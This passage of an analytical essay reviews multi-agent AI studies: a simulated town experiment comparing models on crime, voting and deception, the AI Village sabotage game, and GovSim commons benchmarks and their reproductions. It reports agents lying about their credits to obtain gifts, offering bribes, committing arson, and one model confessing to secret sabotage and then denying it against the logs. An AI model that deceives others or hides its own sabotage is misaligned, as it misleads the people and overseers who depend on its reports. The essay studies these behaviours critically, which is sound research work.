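The Gemini town is harder to judge. It had the densest network of relationships of the five towns, with 43 of the 90 possible links. Its 73% approval rate falls within the 55–85% range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy because it leaves room for real disagreement. But the town also had by far the most crime, and the figures show no sign that friendships or debate reduced it. The researchers call the town's condition a "shared hallucination" because the agents kept up elaborate stories that had no basis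 in the actual state of the town.

### Ninety-eight per cent in favour

The Claude town had the most active legislature of the single-model towns. On the first day its agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity, a system of trust scores and a rule that public research claims must be testable. They cast 332 votes in all, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this a "rubber-stamp dynamic".

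Part of the number comes from how voting works. In a town of ten, a proposal passes at the sixth vote in favour and voting stops, so agents who haven't voted yet can't record an objection. In the Claude town, each proposal received 5.7 votes on average, about what we'd expect if almost every proposal went straight through. Some opposition may be missing from the record. But the agents cast only about seven votes against anything in 15 days, so opponents would have had to arrive late nearly every time for the voting rule to explain why there were so few.

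Ten copies of one model may also simply agree, because they have the same training and much the same information, and a sensible proposal will seem sensible to all of them. The heise online article *Research simulation* jokes that either the laws were all excellent or the town was a kind of East Germany where nobody was allowed to dissent. Agreement among copies is more likely than either explanation.

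Still, the agents had clear instructions to disagree. Every prompt told them to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything. Anchor's role was to challenge the others when they agreed too easily, but in the Claude town Anchor instead proposed the rule about research claims, which passed with six votes. The laws closely follow the role descriptions, and the agents seem to have been writing their roles into law more than responding to problems in the town. Flora, whose role was to design taxes and penalties that made inactivity expensive, proposed the tax on inactivity. The risk researcher's role involved making wagers, and the town adopted an article on accountability for wagers.

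The town stayed peaceful, but Akkil and colleagues didn't measure whether agents obeyed the 32 articles they had passed, so we can't tell whether the articles contributed to the peace. Claude agents that commit no crimes on the first day may not need laws to prevent crimes on the fifteenth. A better test of the legislature would be to have one agent propose something plainly harmful and see whether it passes.

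### Lies in a town without crime

The Claude agents didn't steal, but some of them lied about money. To look for deception, Akkil and colleagues ran all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns through another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared what it flagged with the town's records. They needed the records because the model made many mistakes, such as flagging agents for "fabricating" thefts that had really happened.

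In the Claude town, 18 flags for false pleas of poverty proved correct. Typically, an agent told a series of neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. This is a form of free-riding, because the agent lives on its neighbours' generosity and saves its own credits. Neighbours who learn that such pleas are often false may also ignore a real one.

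The other towns had fewer confirmed cases: seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. This comparison probably makes the Claude agents look worse than they were. The same lie sent to five neighbours counts five times, and the Claude town's 29 flags came from only about six episodes. (The other 11 flags were for experiments in which agents announced that they would spread false claims and measure the reaction.) The Claude agents also lived longer than the Grok agents and so had more time to lie, and the two towns had about the same number of confirmed false pleas per agent per day. The Gemini town's low count came from a judge in the same model family, which may have missed more cases there.

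The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days. The first two flags came on the tenth day, and the number then rose until the end of the run. A test of two or three days would have found no flags, which is probably the study's best argument for running such experiments for weeks.

Agents proposed corrupt deals more often than they carried them out. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no bribes. In one of the two trades, the agent who had been paid publicly rejected the deal and returned the money.

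### The mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. It had more votes and more disagreement than any other town, and only three of its agents survived.

Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. About one in 13 of Flora's actions was a violation, and Flora burned three buildings on the fourth day and 12 on the twelfth. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three violations, even though its role was to create conflict.

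The exact numbers are doubtful. The company's summary gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, and the paper doesn't explain why its count is different. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another. But Flora and Mira still committed most of the town's crimes, since they would account for 61% of the total even if other agents committed all the crimes missing from the paper's count.

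According to ThePrint, which cites *The Guardian*, agents worried about the behaviour of Mira and its partner, Flora, eventually drafted an "agent removal act" on their own initiative, and the town used it to delete Mira. Akkil and colleagues report that Mira itself cast the deciding vote. It called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" in its diary. Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove Flora.

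This is the clearest case in Emergence World of agents creating their own sanction. A graduated sanction, such as making a farmer miss a turn of water, lets the offender behave better next season. Deletion is about as far from that as possible because it leaves the agent no chance to change.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have started to restrain themselves. Their summary gives the simpler explanation that crime levelled off when seven of the agents died. At least one of the two main offenders was among the dead.

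The survivors then tried to rebuild. They approved the creation of a new agent called Lux, wrote a protocol for welcoming it and published a letter telling it that its arrival would change everything. The town hall administrator, a language model that carries out approved proposals, marked the job as done, but Lux never appeared.

### Did bad company corrupt the Claude agents?

Akkil and colleagues use "normative drift" to mean that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. To test this, they compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in the mixed town and among agents running the same model, measuring violations as a share of all actions. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole population, not just of the model.

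| Model | Agents in mixed town | Among its own kind | In mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

Much of the publicity was about Claude. According to the company's summary, Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they shared a town with other models, and might have learned this from their peers. Yetman (2026) repeated in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* that the Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town, but didn't say how many. Angelo (2026) called Claude the safest model in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* and didn't mention these crimes.

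The two Claude agents, Lovely and Kade, committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade, which took more than 4,000 of those actions, committed all three on the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

The claim that Claude agents turned to crime is true of only one agent, Kade, which committed crimes against one neighbour on one day. Kade does not seem to have been picking up the local norms. If it had learned from Flora that arson and theft were acceptable, it would presumably have tried them on others too, but it targeted only the neighbour who had burned down its home. This looks more like the behaviour of the laboratory players who paid to punish free-riders, or those who took revenge. Kade's behaviour did change, since it had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, but nobody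 there had burned down its house.

If anything, the honesty results suggest the opposite. Claude agents told 18 confirmed lies in the all-Claude town and none in the mixed town. But the mixed town had only two Claude agents, and lies come in clusters, so the difference could easily be chance.

Grok's behaviour changed much more than Claude's. Its agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a mostly law-abiding majority, which is possible, though the mixed town also had two agents who committed 216 violations. The change could also be due to roles, because the three Grok agents in the mixed town had a different set of roles from the ten in the Grok town. The first day's fights in the Grok town involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora, but Anchor and Flora ran on Gemini in the mixed town. Blackbox still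 ran on Grok and committed nine of the ten Grok violations there.

To separate the effect of an agent's companions from the effect of its role, the researchers would need to compare each agent with the one that had the same role and model in the single-model town. They do this for Kade. They also report that the agent in the risk researcher's role had a violation rate of 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude, which is decent evidence that the model matters. But they don't give the role-by-role comparison for Grok, which had the biggest change in the table.

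The results from the mixed town make it plausible that agents behave differently depending on which other agents are around them, but they don't show that bad behaviour spreads. Only Claude's rate of bad behaviour rose by more than a negligible amount, and it rose from zero because of a single episode of retaliation.

### How far to trust the results

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report one representative run. They say the general outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is best. We can't tell how much the numbers varied without the other runs, so large differences, such as whether everyone dies, are more reliable than smaller ones, such as 18 lies compared with seven.

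The four models were also not equivalent. The researchers chose cheaper models because each run involved so many calls, and they describe the four as matched by cost. But Claude Sonnet is the middle tier of Anthropic's range, while GPT-5-mini is a small model by design, and Grok ran in a mode without step-by-step reasoning. The Claude agents may have done better because they were better at planning and using tools, not because they were more inclined to follow the rules. This difference in skill matters most for survival, which depended on remembering to earn credits and recharge, and less for arson, which takes little skill to avoid.

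Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the result. Its researchers conclude that training alone can't make agents safe and that software should block forbidden actions outright, and Gizmodo pointed out that the company sells such technology. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it's a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. The researchers published their prompts and logs, which makes this easier, and many of the problems described above are visible only because they released so much detail.

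Stronger models might do better. Akkil and colleagues have announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, but press coverage as late as November 2026 still covered only the first. If the new GPT agents survive and the new Grok agents stop fighting under the same prompts and rules, that would be strong evidence that the first towns failed because their models were weak. Greater capability is less likely to end the lying seen in the Claude town, because lying about a bank balance takes some skill.

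### Records that nobody reads

The AI Village is a looser experiment in which the research group AI Digest gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal, such as raising money for charity. It started with four agents and now has 27, which run for eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes what she saw as an outside observer. She had no control group, so her account is good evidence that certain things happen, but not of how often or why they happen.

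One of her main findings is that the agents write a great deal down and rarely look at it again. They write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later relearn from scratch. They can now search the Village's whole history, but this hasn't fixed the problem. The Taos Valley's old water agreements still work only because people go back to them when there is a dispute, whereas agents that don't consult their records have to rely on whatever each one happens to remember.

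The agents' memories are not very reliable. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to save, and when its memory file grows too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. This process tends to preserve conclusions but lose the doubts and reasons behind them. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artifacts for their successors. The artifacts helped knowledge last only when later agents read and reworked them.

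Bad records are a particular problem for a group that wants to punish rule-breakers. In one Village project, the agents built a game together. Each day, any of them might secretly be assigned to sabotage it by hiding a reference to an egg in the code, and the group could vote out suspects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records. The agent that first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

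The agents also voted out two innocent agents. They removed GPT-5 after another agent wrongly concluded that GPT-5's badly indented code contained a hidden egg message. They removed an agent called Claude Code after a technical fault, and let the vote stand when a human administrator explained the next day that the fault was real. One agent later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

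## Do agents fail because they cannot foresee the effects of what they take?

To do better on the GovSim lake, an agent mostly needs to understand one number, the sustainability threshold, which is half the current stock, whereas in a simulated town it is hard to say what the agent would need to understand. Piatti and colleagues, who published the benchmark in 2024, concluded that most models ruined the resource because they could not work out the long-term effects of their catches. Other researchers have since rerun the experiment several times with newer models and altered prompts.

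### The original results

GovSim's agents played three versions of the game, set at a lake, a pasture and a river. In the 100-hectare pasture, each sheep eats one hectare a month before the remaining grass doubles. In the river, each pallet of goods a factory makes pollutes 1% of the water before the remaining clean water doubles. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times with each model, for 15 runs per model. The table covers the 13 models in their main results.

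| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

The order of the top three models means little, since each is only one run ahead of the next. But the gap between them and the bottom eight, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, is far too large to be due to chance.

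Most of the bottom eight failed immediately. Llama-3-70B's agents took everything in the first month of every run. Agents make their first catch before their first discussion, so these groups collapsed before their agents had talked to each other. A norm breaking down or going unenforced cannot explain these collapses, because no norm existed yet.

The benchmark also reports over-usage, the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold. The published formula compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group, so five agents who each took 20 tons from a full lake would empty it and still have an over-usage of 0%. The software probably compares each catch with an equal share of the threshold instead, because *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% over-usage for runs in which GPT-4o-mini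 agents took exactly 20 tons each.

### Can the models do the arithmetic?

To find out why some models did better, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four written tests of 150 problems. The table shows the share of the variation in survival time between models that each test score accounts for ($R^2$, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

| What the test asks for | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Predict what happens to the resource | 0.69 |
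| Choose a sustainable catch, without a group to consult | 0.92 |
| Calculate the threshold, given that everyone takes the same | 0.76 |
| Calculate the threshold, after working out what the others will take | 0.82 |

Piatti and colleagues stress the last test. Their introduction gives a correlation of 0.83 between forming beliefs about others and survival time, although an $R^2$ of 0.82 would imply a correlation of about 0.91. The relationship is strong either way. But the models often scored poorly, and none chose a sustainable catch in more than 30% of the problems when it had to decide alone.

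This is weaker evidence than it looks, because stronger models are better at almost everything. A test of an unrelated skill, such as French grammar, might also have predicted survival. Many of the models survived for about one month, so a few strong ones largely determine the fit.

The comparison between scenarios is more informative. Models did better at the lake than at the pasture or the river, although all three have the same mathematics and rewards. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because the lake involves only one variable, fish, while the others require agents to convert between sheep and grass or between pallets and clean water. A purely greedy agent that understood all three games would have no reason to treat them differently. But the models have presumably read much more about overfishing than about pallets, so familiarity could also explain the difference.

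*Theory of Scene* found the same ordering with a much newer model, Qwen3.5-35B. Groups that could not talk lasted an average of 5.6 months at the lake, 2.6 at the pasture and 1.4 at the river. The paper also comes close to directly testing whether beliefs about others matter, because it varies how the agents reason while keeping the model and the game the same.

With ordinary instructions, groups lasted 3.2 months on average across the three scenarios. Telling agents to predict one another's catches and respond to the prediction raised this only to 3.9. Groups lasted 5.6 months when agents tested hypotheses about one another's strategies, but 2.0 when they inferred the intentions behind past actions. Prediction can backfire because an agent that expects the others to fish heavily has a reason to fish first.

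Groups survived longest, at 10.2 months, when each agent considered whether they were all drawing on the same resource and how to divide it. When agents were not told to check whether their claims overlapped, survival fell to 7.0 months, because they divided up the whole stock instead of the part that would grow back. This supports the view that agents fail through poor reasoning, though they seem to have lacked the idea of sharing out a sustainable harvest more than an accurate picture of the other agents.

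### What talking adds

Piatti and colleagues also removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Over-usage rose by 22% according to the main text, or 21% according to the introduction. They don't make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. With discussion, the four models averaged about 24% over-usage, so the figure without it could be about 29% if the increase is relative, or about 45% to 46% if it is in percentage points.

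In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of the remarks as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and 1% as punishing others or making excuses. A human annotator agreed with the model's more detailed labels 72% of the time. Agents that had taken too much usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

Talking may help because it makes up for poor foresight. If each agent has a modest chance of finding the right limit alone, at least one of five is more likely to find it, and that agent then only has to persuade the others. But talking also lets agents make promises, which helped people in the laboratory even when they already understood the game. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

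### A moral question or a quota?

If agents fail because they can't foresee the effects of what they take, telling them the effects should help. Piatti and colleagues tried this using universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" They added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival time rose by four months, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 tons or the equivalent.

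But the amount in the sentence is the sustainability threshold, so the agents no longer have to work it out. They might have thought about what would happen if everyone overfished, or they might have just treated the number as a quota. Curvo and colleagues reran the fishery with and without the sentence, with three runs for each model taken from the original study. The table shows the average number of months survived.

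| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |

GPT-4o-mini's agents went from emptying the lake in the first month to taking exactly 10 tons each, every month, for a year. It is unlikely that they had been knowingly greedy, because the sentence gave them no new reason to care about the others and no penalty for taking more.

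GPT-4o's results suggest that much of the sentence's effect came from the number in it. Its agents were overcautious without the sentence, taking about 6 tons each a month, and took 9.7 with it. An appeal to think of everyone else would hardly make cautious agents take more fish, but a quota would.

Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, reached the same conclusion by comparing several kinds of prompt. Universalization improved survival, but mostly because of its numerical instruction, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. It would be useful to test agents with a false limit. If agents told that 15 tons was safe all took 15, they would be following the number without checking it against the lake, whereas agents that understood the dynamics would notice that the stock was falling.

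Either reading counts against the idea that the prompt teaches agents to govern themselves. In a real fishery, nobody announces the right catch each month. The successful groups Ostrom studied had to find workable limits themselves and revise them when conditions changed.

### What the reproductions changed

The original study claimed that only the largest and most powerful models can sustain the resource, and Curvo and colleagues' results supported this. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted the full year, as did DeepSeek-V3, a very large model that was not in the original study, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models failed. Curvo and colleagues ran only the fishery, the easiest of the three scenarios.

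Silverio found an exception in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which sustained the resource with about a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3-70B. Its developers had trained it on the written reasoning of a larger model. This fits the finding by van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* that models trained to reason do better at GovSim than general models of similar size. Older models in their experiments gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. So size mattered in 2024 largely because larger models reasoned better, and smaller models have since learned to reason well enough.

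Better reasoning should help in GovSim because overfishing soon hurts the overfisher too. It may not help when defecting leaves an agent better off, and reasoning models often free-ride in the public goods game.

Curvo and colleagues also found that translating the prompts into Japanese made little difference to survival, but changing the story made a large difference even when the mathematics stayed the same. In the changed story, the agents share a house and have to remove trash before the house becomes unlivable. Of 11 models that played both versions, three survived every run at the lake and eight survived every run in the house.

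Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents might be averse to losses, as people are. A simpler explanation is that some models do a lot of whatever the task is about. Such a model would empty the lake in one version and clean the house in the other without understanding either task. If so, lasting 12 months isn't always a sign of foresight.

The groups that mixed models show how much damage agents can do in the first month. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year. With three, every run collapsed after about a month. The GPT-4o-mini agents often agreed to take less once the others had explained the problem, but by then there might be too few fish left.

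In one conversation from these runs, an agent called Luke admits taking 20 tons, and another called John proposes that everybody take 10 from now on. Luke accepts, but that limit is right only for a full lake, and the lake is no longer full. If the other four had taken 10 tons each, the stock would have recovered only to 80 tons, and the group could then safely take 8 each. If all five kept to the agreement and took 10, the stock would fall to 60 and then 20, and they would empty the lake in the fourth month.

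John was a DeepSeek-V3 agent, and the DeepSeek groups avoided this by cutting their catches further when the stock ran low. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, about what we'd expect if they had stuck to a catch of 10. GPT-4-turbo had taken exactly the sustainable amount when every agent took the same amount. It may have been able to find the right catch for a full lake but not to adjust it when the stock ran low.

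### How far have newer models solved the game?

Rehm has the broadest results for recent models. In his version of the fishery, agents can talk but need 7 tons a round to survive. The table shows his five runs for each model with a stable lake, no lawmaking, and extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | Reached round 12 with anyone left | Reached round 12 with nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
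| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Models have clearly improved since 2024. Seven of the eight kept the fish population from collapsing in at least three runs, even though most are not their makers' largest models. The crudest kind of overfishing, in which a single agent takes more than the whole group's threshold, has also almost disappeared, occurring in at most about 1% of catches.

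But the results don't closely follow size or general ability. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups lasted 2.6 rounds on average and overfished in every round. Claude Sonnet 4.5's groups used the lake almost fully, but they overfished in about a fifth of rounds and lost the lake in two of five runs. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but on average fewer than two of the five were left at the end, because the others had caught too little to survive.

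GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record may be partly due to the rules. Its agents appear to have taken exactly 7 tons each in every round, which is the minimum they needed to survive and also happens to be safe for the lake. As with universalization, the prompt contained a number that would keep the group alive if everyone took it. The original game has no minimum, so the same model would have to work out a safe catch itself.

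*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests a related game in which four equal players, who cannot talk, draw on a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to that limit. GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B each sustained the pool in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in only two. GPT-4o-mini emptied the GovSim lake in its first month, so this game must be easier for it. One difference is that Borah's players also earn money from what they leave in the pool. A player who takes another $3 earns $1 more but loses 75 cents from its share of what remains, so it gains little by overusing the pool.

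So greater capability has prevented much of the failure at an undisturbed lake where agents can talk, but not reliably. None of these experiments used the most capable models of late 2026. It would be surprising if those models couldn't do the arithmetic, but Haiku's result is a reason to test whether they will use it.

Foresight is also harder when conditions change. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let the growth multiplier vary at random between 1 and 3. If the multiplier is $g$, a group can take at most a fraction $1 - 1/g$ of the stock without shrinking it. For a full lake, that limit ranges from zero to about 67 tons, and the agents have to choose their catch before they know the multiplier. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as those without, so better coordination could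 still help considerably in this version.

Borah also tested whether models that understand the game play it well. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of his written problems, and all six models he tested preferred a sustainable strategy to immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. He then made one of the four players a king, who moves last and may take everything that is left. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left, and the pool never survived past the first round. The model therefore depleted the pool even though it could work out a sustainable amount, but it may not have applied that reasoning while playing.

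## Do agents fail because they are selfish, or because their users are?

Borah's kings could work out a sustainable amount and still took nearly everything, so foresight alone doesn't preserve a shared resource. An agent's goals also matter, and they come partly from the model's training and partly from the prompt. In a simulation, researchers write the prompt, but elsewhere it usually comes from a user, who may care only about their own results.

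### Two meanings of "aligned"

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. They note that other writers use the word in a "thicker" sense that also requires the agent's actions to be good or beneficial. In a commons, an agent aligned in the first sense faithfully serves its user, while one aligned in the thicker sense also gives weight to the group.

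Hammond and colleagues point out that an assistant asked for a restaurant table on Friday could book one at every restaurant in town within minutes and let the user decide later. One assistant doing this causes little trouble, but if they all do it, every restaurant is fully booked and then half empty on the night. This can happen even when every agent serves its user well and no user wishes anyone harm.

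Agents that faithfully serve their users face the same social dilemmas as those users. An agent that gave weight to the group would book one table, but its user might then find that other people's assistants had taken all of them. Even a considerate user therefore has a reason to want an agent that books several.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many assistants that share one online service with limited capacity. Each can send requests aggressively or hold back, and if too many are aggressive, the service slows down for everyone. Programs gathering training data for language models have already caused a similar problem, sending so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

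### Nine thousand strategies

To study this at scale, Willis and colleagues had models write strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then translated it into a short program, which played the game. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that was "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and half for one that was "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". The researchers call the two resulting sets Collective and Selfish. The models wrote 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

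The programs played three games of 20 rounds. The public goods game has a multiplier of 2, and each player either contributes 1 unit or keeps it. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes 1 unit, and otherwise the contributions are wasted. In the common-pool game, each player takes either a modest share of a stock or twice as much. The stock grows back fully if everyone takes the modest share, but they empty it in one round if everyone takes double.

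The table shows how often the strategies cooperated when Willis and colleagues ran them against every possible sequence of choices by three opponents over seven rounds. The first figure in each cell is for Collective strategies and the second for Selfish ones.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
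| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

The user's instruction matters a great deal, but the models also interpret the same instruction differently. In the common-pool game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated only slightly more often than Claude's Selfish ones. Wording mattered too, as all three models wrote strategies for the word "collective" in that game that were closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective strategies.

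Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, apparently because many of its Selfish strategies start by cooperating. In the common-pool game, however, Gemini groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective, so selfish users can't be the cause of that failure.

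In the published code, a typical Collective strategy from GPT cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the group cooperated in the previous round. A typical Selfish strategy from GPT defects at first and starts cooperating after two rounds in which at least half of its opponents cooperated. If 32 players use each program, all 64 contribute from the third round until the last, when the Selfish players defect. Over the whole game, players make 92.5% of the possible contributions.

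If one player switches from the first program to the second, only 31 contribute in the first round. That is less than half, so the remaining Collective players stop, and nobody contributes again. The group makes 2.4% of the possible contributions. Actual groups contain many strategies, so they have no single tipping point like this. But the example shows that defection is poor evidence of selfishness, because 31 of the 64 defectors had "benevolent" instructions.

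### Why large groups do worse

In the public goods game, a player in a group of $n$ gets back $2/n$ for each unit contributed. That is 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, although the group gains 1 unit either way. Similarly, in the common-pool game, one player who takes double from a full stock leaves noticeably less for the next round in a small group, but hardly any less in a large one.

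| Group size | Contributor gets back | Net cost of contributing | Stock next round if one player takes double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 84% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 97% |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 99% |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 99.8% |

Free-riders are also harder to punish in a large group. Players see only how many others cooperated, so the only way to punish a defector is to defect as well, which hurts everybody. In a group of four, the threat of retaliation may work, because the others will notice if one player stops contributing. In a group of 64, each of the others sees 62 cooperators instead of 63. If they ignore the difference, the defector goes unpunished, but if they defect in response, one free-rider can end cooperation for everyone.

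### When users copy whoever earns most

Willis and colleagues also simulated what might happen if users could change their minds. Each of 512 users starts with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the users' agents play at least four games in random groups. Each user $i$ then compares results with a random other user $j$ and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

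$$p_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\tilde{\pi}_j - \tilde{\pi}_i)}},$$

where $\tilde{\pi}$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly users respond to differences. The main experiments use $\beta = 1$. If $j$ earned 0.1 more than $i$, the chance of copying is 52.5%, and if $j$ earned 0.1 less, it is still 47.5%. Users therefore make many mistakes, but the slight bias towards success adds up over 2,000 generations. There is also a 0.25% chance per generation that a user's model changes at random, and the same chance for the attitude. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, with welfare scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

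| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In the public goods game, the welfare score is the share of choices that were contributions, so almost nobody contributed in groups of 64. The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better, since a group of 64 in which everyone defects would score 24%. That score is above zero because the worst possible outcome is to fall one contribution short and waste all the others. In the common-pool game, 15% means that players harvested about 2.4 times the full stock over 20 rounds, when they could have harvested 10.5 times.

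Groups of four did much better, even in the collective-risk game, where only 18% of users were Collective. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups contain only Collective agents by luck, and that these groups earn enough to attract imitators. If half the users are Collective, a Collective agent has about a one in eight chance of being grouped with three others like it, and practically no chance of being grouped with 63. But when the researchers raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which should average out such luck, the results hardly changed. Small groups more likely do well because each agent's choice visibly affects the others, and many of the strategies respond to it.

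The exact figures depend on $\beta$, but larger groups did worse in all three games at every value tested (0.25, 1 and 4).

Users in this model don't have to be selfish by nature. A user with a cooperative agent sees that someone else's agent earns more, copies it, and makes the problem slightly worse. But the model assumes that users look only at payoffs, leaving out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching, and any conscience about what the agent does.

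Experiments suggest that at least some people would choose differently. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), people chose or programmed agents to play for them in a game where a group that missed its target would probably lose everything. Delegation made cooperation more common. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, suggests that programming an agent works as a commitment, because people can't change course in anger halfway through. Still, people who choose a fair agent may switch once they see that others are earning more.

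The set-up also makes failure more likely. Agents have only two choices each round, so they can't cut back a little, as GovSim's agents can. They are anonymous and can't talk, and the prompt tells the model that there are no shared norms. These conditions fit a busy online service better than a fishing village, where people know their neighbours. Because the attitude comes from the prompt, the study shows what models do when someone asks them to be selfish, but gives little evidence of how selfish they are by default.

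### Selfish agents that cooperate

Agents with selfish instructions don't always fail. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas with two or three players. When players met only once, the recent models almost always defected, and players gained on average 7% of what full cooperation would have added. In a simulation where better-scoring models became more common, the gain fell to 2%.

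When the same players met repeatedly and could see one another's past moves, they gained 59%, and the simulated competition raised this to 99%. Copying successful agents therefore strengthened cooperation here, although it destroyed cooperation in Willis's groups of 64. An agent that defects against a partner it will meet again can expect that partner to defect in return, and the models often gave self-interest as their reason to cooperate. When partners changed every round, the gain was only 32% if agents could see a new partner's record, and 23% if they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

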